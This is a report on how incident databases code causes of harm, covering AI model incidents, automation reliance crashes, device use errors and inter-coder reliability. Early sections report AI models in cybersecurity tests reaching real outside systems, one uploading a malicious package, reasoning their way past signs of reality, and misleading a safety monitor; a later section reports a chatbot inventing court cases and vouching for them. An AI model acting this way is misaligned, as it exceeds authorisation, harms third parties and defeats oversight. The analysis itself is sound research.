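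The AI schemes provide even less for recording harm caused by interaction between components. Their closest fields are CSET's question about interaction with another AI and the OECD reporting framework's question about multiple systems.

### Claude models in real computer systems

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that three of its models had entered the real computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's machine. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But the test environment, which belonged to Anthropic's partner company Irregular, did have internet access.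 Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. About six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned, though it still described the configuration error as the proximate cause. The models had pursued the task recklessly and shown "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

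The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

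A coder with a single cause field could defend any of three entries:

| Main cause | Reason to choose it | Repair it suggests | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A sealed environment would have kept the models away from real systems | Isolate test environments and check the isolation | Models continued despite signs that the systems were real |
| Instruction | The models received false information and no limits on where to search | State which systems are in scope | The open connection made the instruction false |
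| Model | Mythos 5 continued in reruns with stronger signs of reality | Change the training | The tests ran in an environment that should have been sealed |

Under MIT's causal taxonomy, the main cause would be "human" for the first two entries and "AI" for the third. The timing would probably be "before deployment", since Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model.

All three factors arguably pass the but-for test. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment, and in July it thought clear limits in the instructions would probably have prevented them too. A model that stopped at the first strong sign of a real system would have done less harm, or none. A set of labels could include all three factors but would still omit how they combined. The open connection made a true instruction false, and the false instruction gave the models a reason to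 dismiss what they found. Because the configuration and the models both failed, these incidents are closer to Perrow's idea of interacting failures than to the reactor accident, in which nothing failed.

The choice of code also determines which other incidents look similar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. If a database coded the first group of incidents as configuration failures, a search for that cause would miss the UK test. A search for model failures would find both.

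Another interaction appeared when Anthropic checked whether its existing monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described the environment as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The code "monitor failed" would be accurate, but it would omit that one model's mistaken account had misled another.

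Anthropic is in the same position as a device manufacturer that codes its own reports. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to the test environment, an explanation that reflects better on a company that sells models. It deserves credit for later publishing a less flattering explanation, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But a database that coded the incidents from the July account would now need to recode them.

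### Teams of AI agents

Harm can also occur when each component does its own task and none is responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that used the same model. In one experiment, the agents were given 400 patient records and wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then tested the program on 100 other records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

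The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and catching 95 per cent of the 28 cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the total would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

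Each basic team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

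Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others. They used another AI model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84 per cent of the original gap, though this does not prove that they caused it. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its coding, although it had to support each entry with a quotation.

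The explanation holds up less well in a second experiment, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap and most other models showed smaller ones. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built from other companies' models may behave differently.

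Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. In STAMP's terms, the team gained a written constraint and a controller to enforce it. The results give the control view some support, because the researchers changed the team's organisation but not the model. However, the specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead, by making the coders' individual decisions more cautious.

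If a hospital used one of these programs and patients died, GMF's annotators might enter "generalization failure", and MIT's codes would probably be AI, unintentional and after deployment. Neither scheme has a field for recording that eight agents each finished their part but nobody tested the whole program.

### Relations and lists

| Scheme | Nearest field | Relation or list? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
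| IMDRF codes, as FDA publishes them | Compatibility problem | A general relation | What each device did to the other, and harm between compatible parts |
| OIICS | Source and secondary source; some combined codes in version 3 | Two objects with fixed roles; a relation in the combined codes | How the objects acted on each other, and any third object |
| NTSB findings | Findings for two or more systems | A list, with causes and factors marked | Whether one system's behaviour affected another's |
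| CSET, second edition | Interaction with another AI | A relation, recorded only as present or absent | Which system affected which, and interactions with people or ordinary software |
| GMF | Several technical failures | A list, with known and potential failures marked | Harm between parts that each worked |
| MIT | Entity | Neither, because the coder picks one main cause | Every other component |

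## Harm caused by operator reliance on automation

Harm from reliance on automation comes from an interaction between a person and a machine. The more reliably a machine works, the less closely people tend to watch it, and the less ready they are when it fails. To code such a case, an analyst has to judge what the operator believed about the machine, and there is less evidence for that than for a broken part.

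### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Parasuraman and Riley use four terms:

- Use: people choose to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse: people rely on automation too much, so they fail to monitor it or make biased decisions.
- Disuse: people neglect automation that could help them, often because of false alarms.
- Abuse: designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance.

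In AI incident databases, "misuse" usually means something malicious, such as fraud, but Parasuraman and Riley use the word for relying on automation too much, which a careful and honest person can do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. The paper's example of relying on automation too little is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

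Reliance harm results from misuse, but abuse is often an underlying cause. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. One accident can therefore involve both misuse by an operator and abuse by a designer.

People can also miss a machine's error for reasons other than trust. Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour on a scan that software has wrongly marked as clear:

| Explanation | What happened | Possible remedy |
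|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The radiologist looked at the scan but deferred to the software | Record a reading before seeing the software's result |
| Complacency | The radiologist had stopped looking closely at scans marked clear | Audit a sample of those scans |
| Loss of skill | The radiologist looked closely but, after years of relying on the software, could no longer recognise the tumour | Practise regularly without the software |
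| Ordinary inattention | A phone call interrupted the reading | Reduce interruptions |

Automation bias and complacency are the clearest forms of reliance harm. Years of reliance can also erode a radiologist's skill, even if the radiologist distrusted the software on the day of the error. If a phone call distracted the radiologist, that distraction is not a reliance harm, because the call would have been just as distracting without the software.

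Definitions of complacency differ in what a coder needs to know to apply them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes complacency as a decline in performance that results from inadequate monitoring of an automated system, which a coder could recognise from a video. The report also quotes a NASA definition that requires an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", so the coder has to know what the operator assumed.

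The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. A more reliable system can therefore lead to more accidents. Suppose a system fails 20 times a year and its operator catches 95 per cent of the failures, so one goes undetected. If an improved version fails only 5 times a year, but the operator watches less closely and catches only 60 per cent, two go undetected.

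### Would this person have checked?

To identify reliance harm, a coder has to judge whether the person would have checked the machine if they had trusted it less. If so, excessive trust was a cause. If the person never checks anything, or was asleep for unrelated reasons, the harm would probably have happened even if they had trusted it less.

Three kinds of evidence help explain why an operator stopped checking the automation, though none is conclusive. The operator may say what they believed, but may have reasons to shift the blame. Records may show how they work without the automation. If most colleagues also stopped checking, trust or workload is a more plausible explanation than one person's carelessness.

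The coder also has to decide how much trust the machine deserved. Suppose the radiologist's software wrongly clears 1 scan in 500, and a proper check takes five minutes. Finding each error would take about 42 hours of checking. That may be worthwhile for cancer but not for a minor condition. A coder who sees only the scan that went wrong will easily conclude that the radiologist should have checked it, without considering the other 499.

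### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that an experimental system was driving at 45 miles per hour. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's evidence gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
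| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, which puts the pedestrian within an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

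The system never identified the pedestrian as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", disregarding the object's previous positions each time the label changed. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in an emergency, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the crash's severity.

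The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the state's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

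In its probable cause statement, the NTSB describes complacency as something Uber failed to address, not as something that affected the operator. It makes that link elsewhere in the report, where it calls prolonged visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Someone who coded only the probable cause would enter "distraction", which would also fit a driver texting in an ordinary car.

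The counterfactual is hard to settle. The operator streamed a video throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A car going 45 miles per hour covers about a third of a mile in that time, so the operator must have been relying on the system to steer, but this does not show that the operator expected it to stop for a pedestrian. The operator had been trained on the system, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge about it as a factor. Boredom would explain the video as well as misplaced confidence would.

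Uber also relied on the operator with little backup or supervision. It had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid radar interference. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

Several changes might have prevented the death. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react in time. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard safety systems might have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The but-for test therefore cannot justify classifying the operator's inattention as the cause and the other items as contributing factors.

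Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, calls the NTSB's division into cause and contributing factors "highly surprising", because the agency had accepted that people monitor automation badly. The objection is strong, because if most people would eventually stop watching, Uber could have predicted the failure and the operator's lapse explains little. In the NTSB's defence, watching a video goes well beyond the gradual loss of attention that affects conscientious operators.

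### A Tesla crash in Florida

In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver was supposed to supervise it constantly. In its 2017 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by allowing the driver to disengage from driving for long periods.

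Data from the steering wheel were part of the evidence that the driver relied on Autopilot. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of them. A sensor that measures force on the wheel can miss a light touch and cannot detect where the driver is looking, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with close supervision.

The Williston statement includes a causal link that the Tempe statement lacks, running from the design to the overreliance and then to the missed lorry. The NTSB treated design differently again after a Tesla using Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018:

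| Crash | The operator's part | The part of design or management |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Inattention due to overreliance: cause | Autopilot's design: contributing factor |
| Culver City, 2018 | Inattention and overreliance: cause | Autopilot's design: cause |
| Tempe, 2018 | Distraction by a phone: cause | Lack of measures against complacency: contributing factor |

A search for "overreliance" as a cause would find the two Tesla crashes but not Tempe, and a search for design would find only Culver City. These differences may partly reflect the facts, but they also result from how the Board worded each statement.

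After Williston, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers are engaged and to alert those who are not. The recommendation implies that carmakers can influence driver inattention, whatever cause the accident report lists.

### What US crash reports record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, collects reports on many more crashes than the NTSB investigates. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires reporting for three years from the date it was issued. It covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). A Level 2 system, such as Autopilot, can steer and control speed together, but a person must stay engaged. An automated driving system can do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

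For both kinds, companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If none of these happened but a vehicle was towed, they must report the crash if it involved an automated driving system, but not a Level 2 system. They also send monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems. Minor crashes caused by overreliance on Level 2 systems can therefore go unreported.

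The system must have been "engaged" at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. Engagement includes an unsuccessful attempt to switch the system on. The criterion would treat these drivers alike:

- One watches the road throughout but brakes too late.
- One is reading messages and never looks up.
- One switches the system off 20 seconds before the crash and then drives into a wall.

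Only the second is a likely case of reliance harm. NHTSA's broad criterion is sensible for finding possible defects, because it prevents a company from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. But meeting the criterion establishes only that reliance was possible.

Other information in a report could help identify overreliance, such as the narrative or whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions its system was built for. Someone using a motorway system on a city street, for example, may well be trusting it too much. But companies may ask NHTSA to keep both the narrative and the domain information confidential.

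The two categories also separate crashes in which people had similar tasks. Under the order, a prototype intended for full automation counts as an automated driving system even if a safety operator is present. The Tempe car would fall into that category and the Teslas into Level 2, although the person in each driver's seat had to watch the system and take over when it failed. NHTSA acknowledges that companies put some systems in the wrong category under earlier versions of the order, and says it is working with them to correct the data.

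NHTSA can investigate further when it sees a pattern. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the agency began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. The pattern suggests a failure to detect stopped vehicles, as in Culver City, but investigators would still need to find out why the drivers did not brake.

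### Use-error codes for medical devices

In medical device reports, the codes closest to reliance are those for user error. The IMDRF terminology has a group of conclusion codes, D11, for events that the user caused "partially or wholly" (CISMeF, *Cause Traced to User*). PMDA's *Annex D 日本語訳*, the Japanese regulator's translation of an earlier edition, lists seven codes in this group, including failure to follow instructions, unintended use error, use past an expiry date and reuse of a single-use device. The current guide also has an eighth, "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse". None of the eight is specific to overreliance. IMDRF (2026) changed none of the user codes in its latest release and added no terms for device problems.

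Suppose someone with chest pain uses a home heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. The monitor correctly reports a normal rhythm. The user takes this as an all-clear, stays at home and has a heart attack. The manufacturer could defend any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion code | Reason to choose it | Traced to |
|---|---|---|
| D1101 Failure to Follow Instructions | The leaflet told users with chest pain to seek help | User |
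| D1102 Unintended Use Error | The user misunderstood what "normal" meant | User |
| D1108 Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse | Many people would take "normal" as an all-clear | User |
| D0102 Human factors | The design did not suit the way frightened people use the monitor at home | Design |
| D09 Labelling | The warning was unclear or hard to find | Labelling |

D1101 is a problem because it is the easiest code to justify. CISMeF's *Failure to Follow Instructions* defines it as covering problems traced to a user who did not follow the manufacturer's instructions. If a manufacturer writes "always verify the result" in the manual, nearly every case of reliance counts as a failure to follow instructions. The code would be accurate, but it would not show whether anyone could realistically verify every result.

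D1108 is more informative. According to CISMeF's *Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse*, it covers uses not intended in the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behavior". This definition implicates the designer, who could have predicted the behaviour, yet the code belongs to the group for causes traced to the user.

Two examples in the IMDRF guide show how easily D1101 and D1108 overlap. In Example 1, coded D1101, a patient with a hip implant plays an intensive sport, against the manufacturer's instructions, and the implant breaks in a fall. In Example 11, coded D1108, a patient puts too much weight on a leg with a metal plate, against the surgeon's instructions, and the plate breaks. The codes may differ because one patient ignored the manufacturer and the other ignored the surgeon, but both behaviors are predictable in people with implants.

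Coders may choose more than one conclusion, so they could combine D1108 with D0102 to record both the user's behaviour and the design that encouraged it. FDA publishes neither code. Its public data could include the device problem code that CISMeF's *Use of Device Problem* defines as a failure to process, service or operate a device as the manufacturer or recognised best practice recommends. That code would put the person with the heart monitor in the same category as a technician who skipped a service. As in the chest X-ray example, it would not record any reliance on the device.

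### Counting use problems

In *More than Algorithms* (2023), an early count of use problems, Lyell and colleagues read 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. They judged that 93 per cent of the problems lay in the device and 7 per cent, or about 19 reports, in its use. The data going into the device was the most common contributor, with a part in 82 per cent of the events.

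Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95 per cent interval 2.5 to 7). This ratio overstates the danger of use errors because of what manufacturers have to report. They must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but a harmless use error usually involves no malfunction and does not have to be reported, so most harmless use errors are missing from the comparison.

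The reports also predate most of today's AI devices. The later studies by Babic and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues cover more devices, but neither separates overreliance from other problems with use. Nobody can tell from these counts whether overreliance is rare or rarely recorded.

### Invented court cases

Outside medicine and transport, a common kind of reliance harm comes from acting on a chatbot's false output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline, and one of his lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. It invented several court decisions, which a colleague did not check before signing the filing that cited them. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they had stood by the cases after others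 questioned them.

The first lawyer is an unusually clear example of overreliance. He told the court that he had not known ChatGPT's output could be false. If he had known, he would presumably have looked the cases up in a legal database. He did make one check: he asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The code "user did not check" would therefore be slightly wrong, because he did check, but with the same system that had produced the error.

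Unlike the first lawyer, his colleague on the filing relied too much on a person rather than on ChatGPT. The colleague trusted the first lawyer's research without knowing where it came from, so trusting ChatGPT less would not have changed what he did.

The AI Incident Database's schemes would record little of this. These are likely codes under their definitions, not the database's own entries:

| Scheme | Likely codes | What they omit |
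|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | Direct link to the technology; autonomy level 3, in which a person makes the decision | Whether either lawyer checked the output |
| GMF | Language model; misinformation generation hazard | Both lawyers |
| MIT, main cause AI | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The lawyers' decision to file |
| MIT, main cause human | Human, unintentional, after deployment | The chatbot's inventions |

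The MIT scheme makes the coder choose between "AI" and "human", but the facts don't support choosing one over the other, because the harm required both the chatbot to invent the cases and the lawyers to file them. Choosing "AI" groups the case with software faults, while choosing "human" groups it with fraud and other deliberate misuse, at least until a user also filters by intent. MIT's subject category for overreliance would be a better way to find the case, but the coder might reasonably choose false information instead.

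### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame accidents in automated systems on a human who had little control over them. This is a reason to distrust any code that names the operator. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

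The legal outcome in Tempe fits this account. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The human factors engineer Michael Wiklund makes a similar complaint about medical devices in MedTech Intelligence's *Medical Device Use Error*, where he describes a "gut instinct" to think that an error was the user's fault.

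On this view, a code for overreliance could make matters worse, because manufacturers code most device reports and could use it to blame customers in technical terms that sound respectable.

One reply is that coders can record reliance as a property of the design by asking how many people would stop checking with the same display, workload and experience of the system's failures. If video showed that 80 of 100 operators regularly looked away for long periods, the main cause would be the job the company had given them, whereas if only one did, that person's conduct would be a better explanation. Uber had cameras that could have shown how often its operators looked away before the Tempe crash.

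Existing definitions allow for this. CISMeF's *Device Use Error* includes errors that arise from "problems with the design of the device", and one of its definitions covers a user's lack of action as well as mistaken actions. The NTSB's Williston statement connects overreliance directly to Autopilot's design. After the Tempe crash, Uber also treated operator attention as something a company can manage. It restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

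The reply is limited because coders seldom know how other users behave, and a manufacturer that does know has little incentive to choose the design code. Recording only the design would also omit relevant conduct, such as streaming a video while supervising a car. But Elish objects mainly to records that treat the operator as the whole explanation. The objection is much weaker against a record that links the operator's reliance to what encouraged it.

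### Where reliance could appear

| Scheme | Nearest field | What it records | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF codes, as FDA publishes them | Use of device problem | Departure from recommended operation or maintenance | Whether the user trusted the device too much |
| IMDRF conclusions, which FDA does not publish | User error; human factors in design | Whether the manufacturer traced the cause to the user, the design or both | How the design encouraged the user's behaviour |
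| OIICS | Source and worker activity | The machine and what the worker was doing | Whether the worker expected the machine to stop |
| OSHA investigation summaries | Human factor | A misjudged hazard | Whether trust in a machine led to the misjudgement |
| NTSB aviation findings | Monitoring; use of equipment | That a person monitored or used a system poorly | Whether reliance explains it, as in the Asiana crash |
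| NHTSA crash reports | Engagement of the system | That the system was on, or someone tried to switch it on, shortly before or during the crash | Whether the driver was watching, and why not |
| CSET, second edition | Autonomy level | Whether a person oversaw the system or made the decision | Whether that person checked the output |
| GMF | Technical failure | A likely fault in the system | The person who acted on the output |
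| MIT | Entity; overreliance and unsafe use | One main cause and one subject category | How the system's error and the person's trust combined |

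## How reliable causal codes are

Adding codes for reliance, interaction or a harmful safeguard would help only if different coders applied them to the same incidents and had the facts to apply them correctly. Researchers test consistency by having several people code the same records independently and measuring inter-rater agreement. They have done this fairly often for human error in aviation but seldom for AI incidents.

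### Agreement by chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents and decide which are cases of protective-mechanism harm. Each picks 5, and 2 of their picks are the same.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 2 | 3 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 92 |

The coders agree on 94 of the 100 incidents, which sounds excellent. But if each had picked 5 incidents at random, they would still have agreed on most of the rest. The expected agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 for a shared "yes" plus 0.95 × 0.95 for a shared "no", or 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

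κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". If two coders each applied a causal code to 50 of 100 incidents and disagreed on six, raw agreement would be 94 per cent and kappa would be 0.88. If each had applied the code to far fewer incidents, the same six disagreements would give a lower kappa, so a rare code can look reliable in a table of raw percentages when it is not.

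Some researchers think kappa is too low for rare categories and use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the same two coders, AC1 is about 0.93 because it gives much more weight than kappa to the 92 incidents that neither picked. Agreement on those incidents is of little use to someone searching for harmful safeguards, who needs to know that both coders picked only 2 of the 8 incidents that either one picked.

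### Human error in aviation

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into four levels, from the acts of a pilot up to the influence of the organisation. The levels contain 19 categories, such as "decision error" and "inadequate supervision". The US Department of Defense uses a version with 147 narrower codes.

*A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* (O'Connor, 2008) tested that version on 123 naval aviators training as safety officers, each of whom coded one of two real accidents. O'Connor measured agreement on a scale from 0, when the group splits evenly over a code, to 1, when everyone gives the same answer, and treated 0.6 as substantial. In the first accident, agreement reached 0.6 for most of the codes that the majority rejected, but for none of the seven codes that at least half of the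 aviators chose.

Two of the codes are relevant to the patterns of harm described earlier. "Caution/warning ignored" could help a researcher find operators who had stopped listening to alarms, but the aviators split evenly on whether it applied to the first accident. "Complacency" is the code closest to reliance harm, and 80 per cent chose it for the second accident, but it still scored only 0.35.

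The aviators also differed from two experts who had coded the accidents together. The experts chose 21 codes for the first accident, and the aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only six. The aviators had only two hours of practice with the system, so more training might have helped.

Coders can disagree about individual causes even when the overall kappa is high. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 military officers code an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. The mean kappa was 0.75, which counts as substantial agreement. Yet only 22.5 per cent of the selected codes named a factor that at least half of the officers agreed was a cause.

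Researchers disagree about how to read such results. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the good overall figures came largely from coders rejecting codes that plainly did not apply. By Burnham's count, only six of the papers specifically tested agreement between coders, and five of those found HFACS unreliable. The Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground accident in October 2015 for this reason.

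In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argued that the 147 extra codes are not part of HFACS itself, and noted that some studies had coders both find the causes in an account and classify them. Shappell developed HFACS with Wiegmann and so has a stake in the answer, but a large experiment supports much of the reply. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) gave 125 trained coders 95 causes already extracted from accident reports. Kappa was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories. For single categories, it ranged from 0.46 for "decision error" to 0.82. In the journal version, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) explain that they chose five causes for each category, so no category was rare.

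Most people who code incidents have to find the causes first, so studies in which coders both find and code the causes are closer to what a database receives. The extra codes can't explain all the disagreement, because *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports low consensus even on the main categories, among both air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a small military organisation. Results from full accident records vary widely. In *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, which covers 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across 18 categories.

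### Tests on device reports and AI incidents

In *A Framework for LLM-Guided and ISO 5338-Aligned Data Engineering*, Muaz, Janjua and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a second coder for device reports. They drew 10,000 MAUDE reports at random and removed duplicates, reports without codes and reports with uninformative codes, which left 2,899. The model read each narrative without seeing the filed codes and chose its own. It matched the device problem code, down to the second level of detail, in 1,728 reports (60 per cent), and the health effect code in 1,224 (42 per cent). When the codes differ, either the model or the manufacturer could be wrong, so these figures do not measure manufacturers' error rates. They suggest that someone who has only the narrative will often choose a different code.

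Tests of AI incident taxonomies are much smaller. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the taxonomy's author and one outside engineer agreed on all 20 incidents they coded, for a kappa of 1.00. That result is still consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 86 per cent. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations invented by a model, with legal liability as the consequence. Both coders chose the category for that consequence, so the code they agreed on does not record the cause, which was the model's false output.

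In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders labelled five AI security incidents. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels the coders shared divided by the number of different labels they used in all. (For the two coders in the table above, the index would be 2/8, or 0.25.) Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was about 0.55, though models have improved a great deal since. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which codes how organisations respond to incidents, reports substantial agreement between two annotators overall but a kappa of 0.17 for one subcategory.

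*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports the best agreement on causes. Engineers sorted 156 failures in running AI services into four broad root causes, using a rulebook they had revised after a pilot. When 31 of the failures were coded again, kappa was 0.89. This task was much easier than choosing among dozens of categories based on a news story, because there were only four categories and the coders were engineers.

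### A language model as coder

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to assign the MIT codes to incidents in the AI Incident Database. In the original version, as Mylius describes it, the model first reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns the causal and subject codes. A second request has the model rate the severity of each harm from the structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool also rates its confidence according to whether the reports contained enough information. In early spot checks, about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

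The MIT AI Risk Repository states on its *Harm Taxonomy* page that the tool's agreement with expert consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and promises an article. So far it has published only a pilot, in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers independently coded 10 incidents, then settled their differences to produce consensus codes, which the researchers compared with the output of eight models.

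Agreement between the two human reviewers was not high. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. On the causal codes, every model scored well above the reviewers' agreement with each other.

This comparison favours the models because it compares their agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose the reviewers agree on 70 per cent of codes, and each reviewer's code is adopted in half of the disagreements. Each reviewer then matches the consensus 85 per cent of the time. A model that matches it 75 per cent of the time would beat the 70 per cent baseline but do worse than either reviewer.

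The causal result is also based on exact matches, with no correction for chance. One of the three causal fields is timing. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an older page, only 2 per cent of incidents were coded as arising before deployment. A program that always entered "after deployment" would match nearly all of those timing codes without using any information about the incidents.

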